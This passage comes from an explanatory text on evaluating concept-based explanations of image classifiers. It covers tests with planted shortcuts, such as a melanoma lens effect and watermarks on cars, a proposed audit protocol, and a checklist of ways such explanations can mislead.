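The audit tests the concept scores, not the final decision. If the "blood vessels" score changes only when someone alters the vessels, the concept's name is probably right, but the model might still not use the concept in its diagnosis. The fidelity figure also needs care because the surrogate is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is the sort of complex surrogate that Kumar and Ahuja warn about. A good fit shows that the responses are predictable, not that they are correct. For abductive and contrastive explanations, the approach is most useful for checking concept vectors. For example, one can cover a car's wheels, then cover an equally large area elsewhere instead, and see whether the strength of "wheels" falls more when the wheels are covered.

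### Networks with planted shortcuts

All these tests leave some doubt about what the right answer is. Researchers can remove most of that doubt by planting a shortcut in the training pictures, so that they know what the network relies on. Rane and colleagues added a microscope-lens effect to pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, and trained ten networks on sets where between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures had the effect. At the output, the effect's share of ICON's total for all listed concepts and classes rose from about zero to 43%.

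The more demanding test used a network that had never seen the effect in training, and sets of pictures in which the effect was increasingly common among melanomas, up to a correlation of 0.94. The network was the same each time, so the importance of the effect should have stayed at zero. ICON's estimate stayed below 1% in the last two layers, but a linear probe's rose to as much as 12% because it was measuring the test pictures rather than the network.

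Comparing layers helped explain the difference. The early layers of both kinds of network represented the effect because it was in the picture. The effect faded in the later layers of networks that had not learned the shortcut, but persisted up to the output in those that had. A concept explanation based on an early layer could therefore flag a shortcut that the network doesn't use in its decision.

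The conceptual counterfactual explanations described earlier passed a test with planted shortcuts, but the heat maps in the watermark experiment failed one. Only the comparison with control networks revealed this failure, because the heat maps for networks that did use the shortcut looked right.

Canizales and colleagues report no test of this kind, but it would suit their method well:

1. Train one network on pictures in which 80% of the cars and 20% of the trucks have a watermark, and a control network on pictures in which half of each do.
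2. Confirm that the shortcut network relies on the watermark, by checking that its accuracy falls when watermarks no longer go with cars.
3. Put "watermark" on the concept list and compute contrastive explanations for the same test pictures with both networks.
4. Count how often "watermark" appears in the explanations of cars.

The concept "watermark" should appear often in explanations of the shortcut network and rarely in explanations of the control. The test is harder to pass when the control has seen watermarks but had no reason to use them than when it has never seen them, because its embeddings are more likely to represent them. Repeating the test without "watermark" on the list of concepts would show whether the method returns an empty explanation, a related word or something misleading.

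Failing such a test is strong evidence against a method, but passing is weaker evidence for it, because planted shortcuts tend to be simple, strong and easy to name. A real network may rely on several faint cues that nobody has thought to list.

### A checklist

| What may be wrong | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The evidence lies outside the concept list | The class survives when every listed concept is erased |
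| Mapping or rebuilding damages the embedding | The class changes before anything is erased |
| The concept vector is unstable | New example pictures or captions give a vector that points elsewhere |
| The vector is broader than its name | Its strength stays high in real photographs that lack the concept |
| The erasure is incomplete | A separately trained detector still finds the concept |
| Any large edit would change the class | Random edits of the same size change it about as often |
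| Monotonicity fails | Restoring an erased concept overturns a set that seemed sufficient |
| A correlated concept gets the credit | Its importance rises with the correlation in the test pictures, although the network is the same |
| The surrogate does the explaining | Random concepts score as well as the real ones |
| Concept scores leak | They predict the class better than the true concept labels do |
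| The explanation doesn't depend on what the network learned | A control network without the shortcut gets the same explanation |
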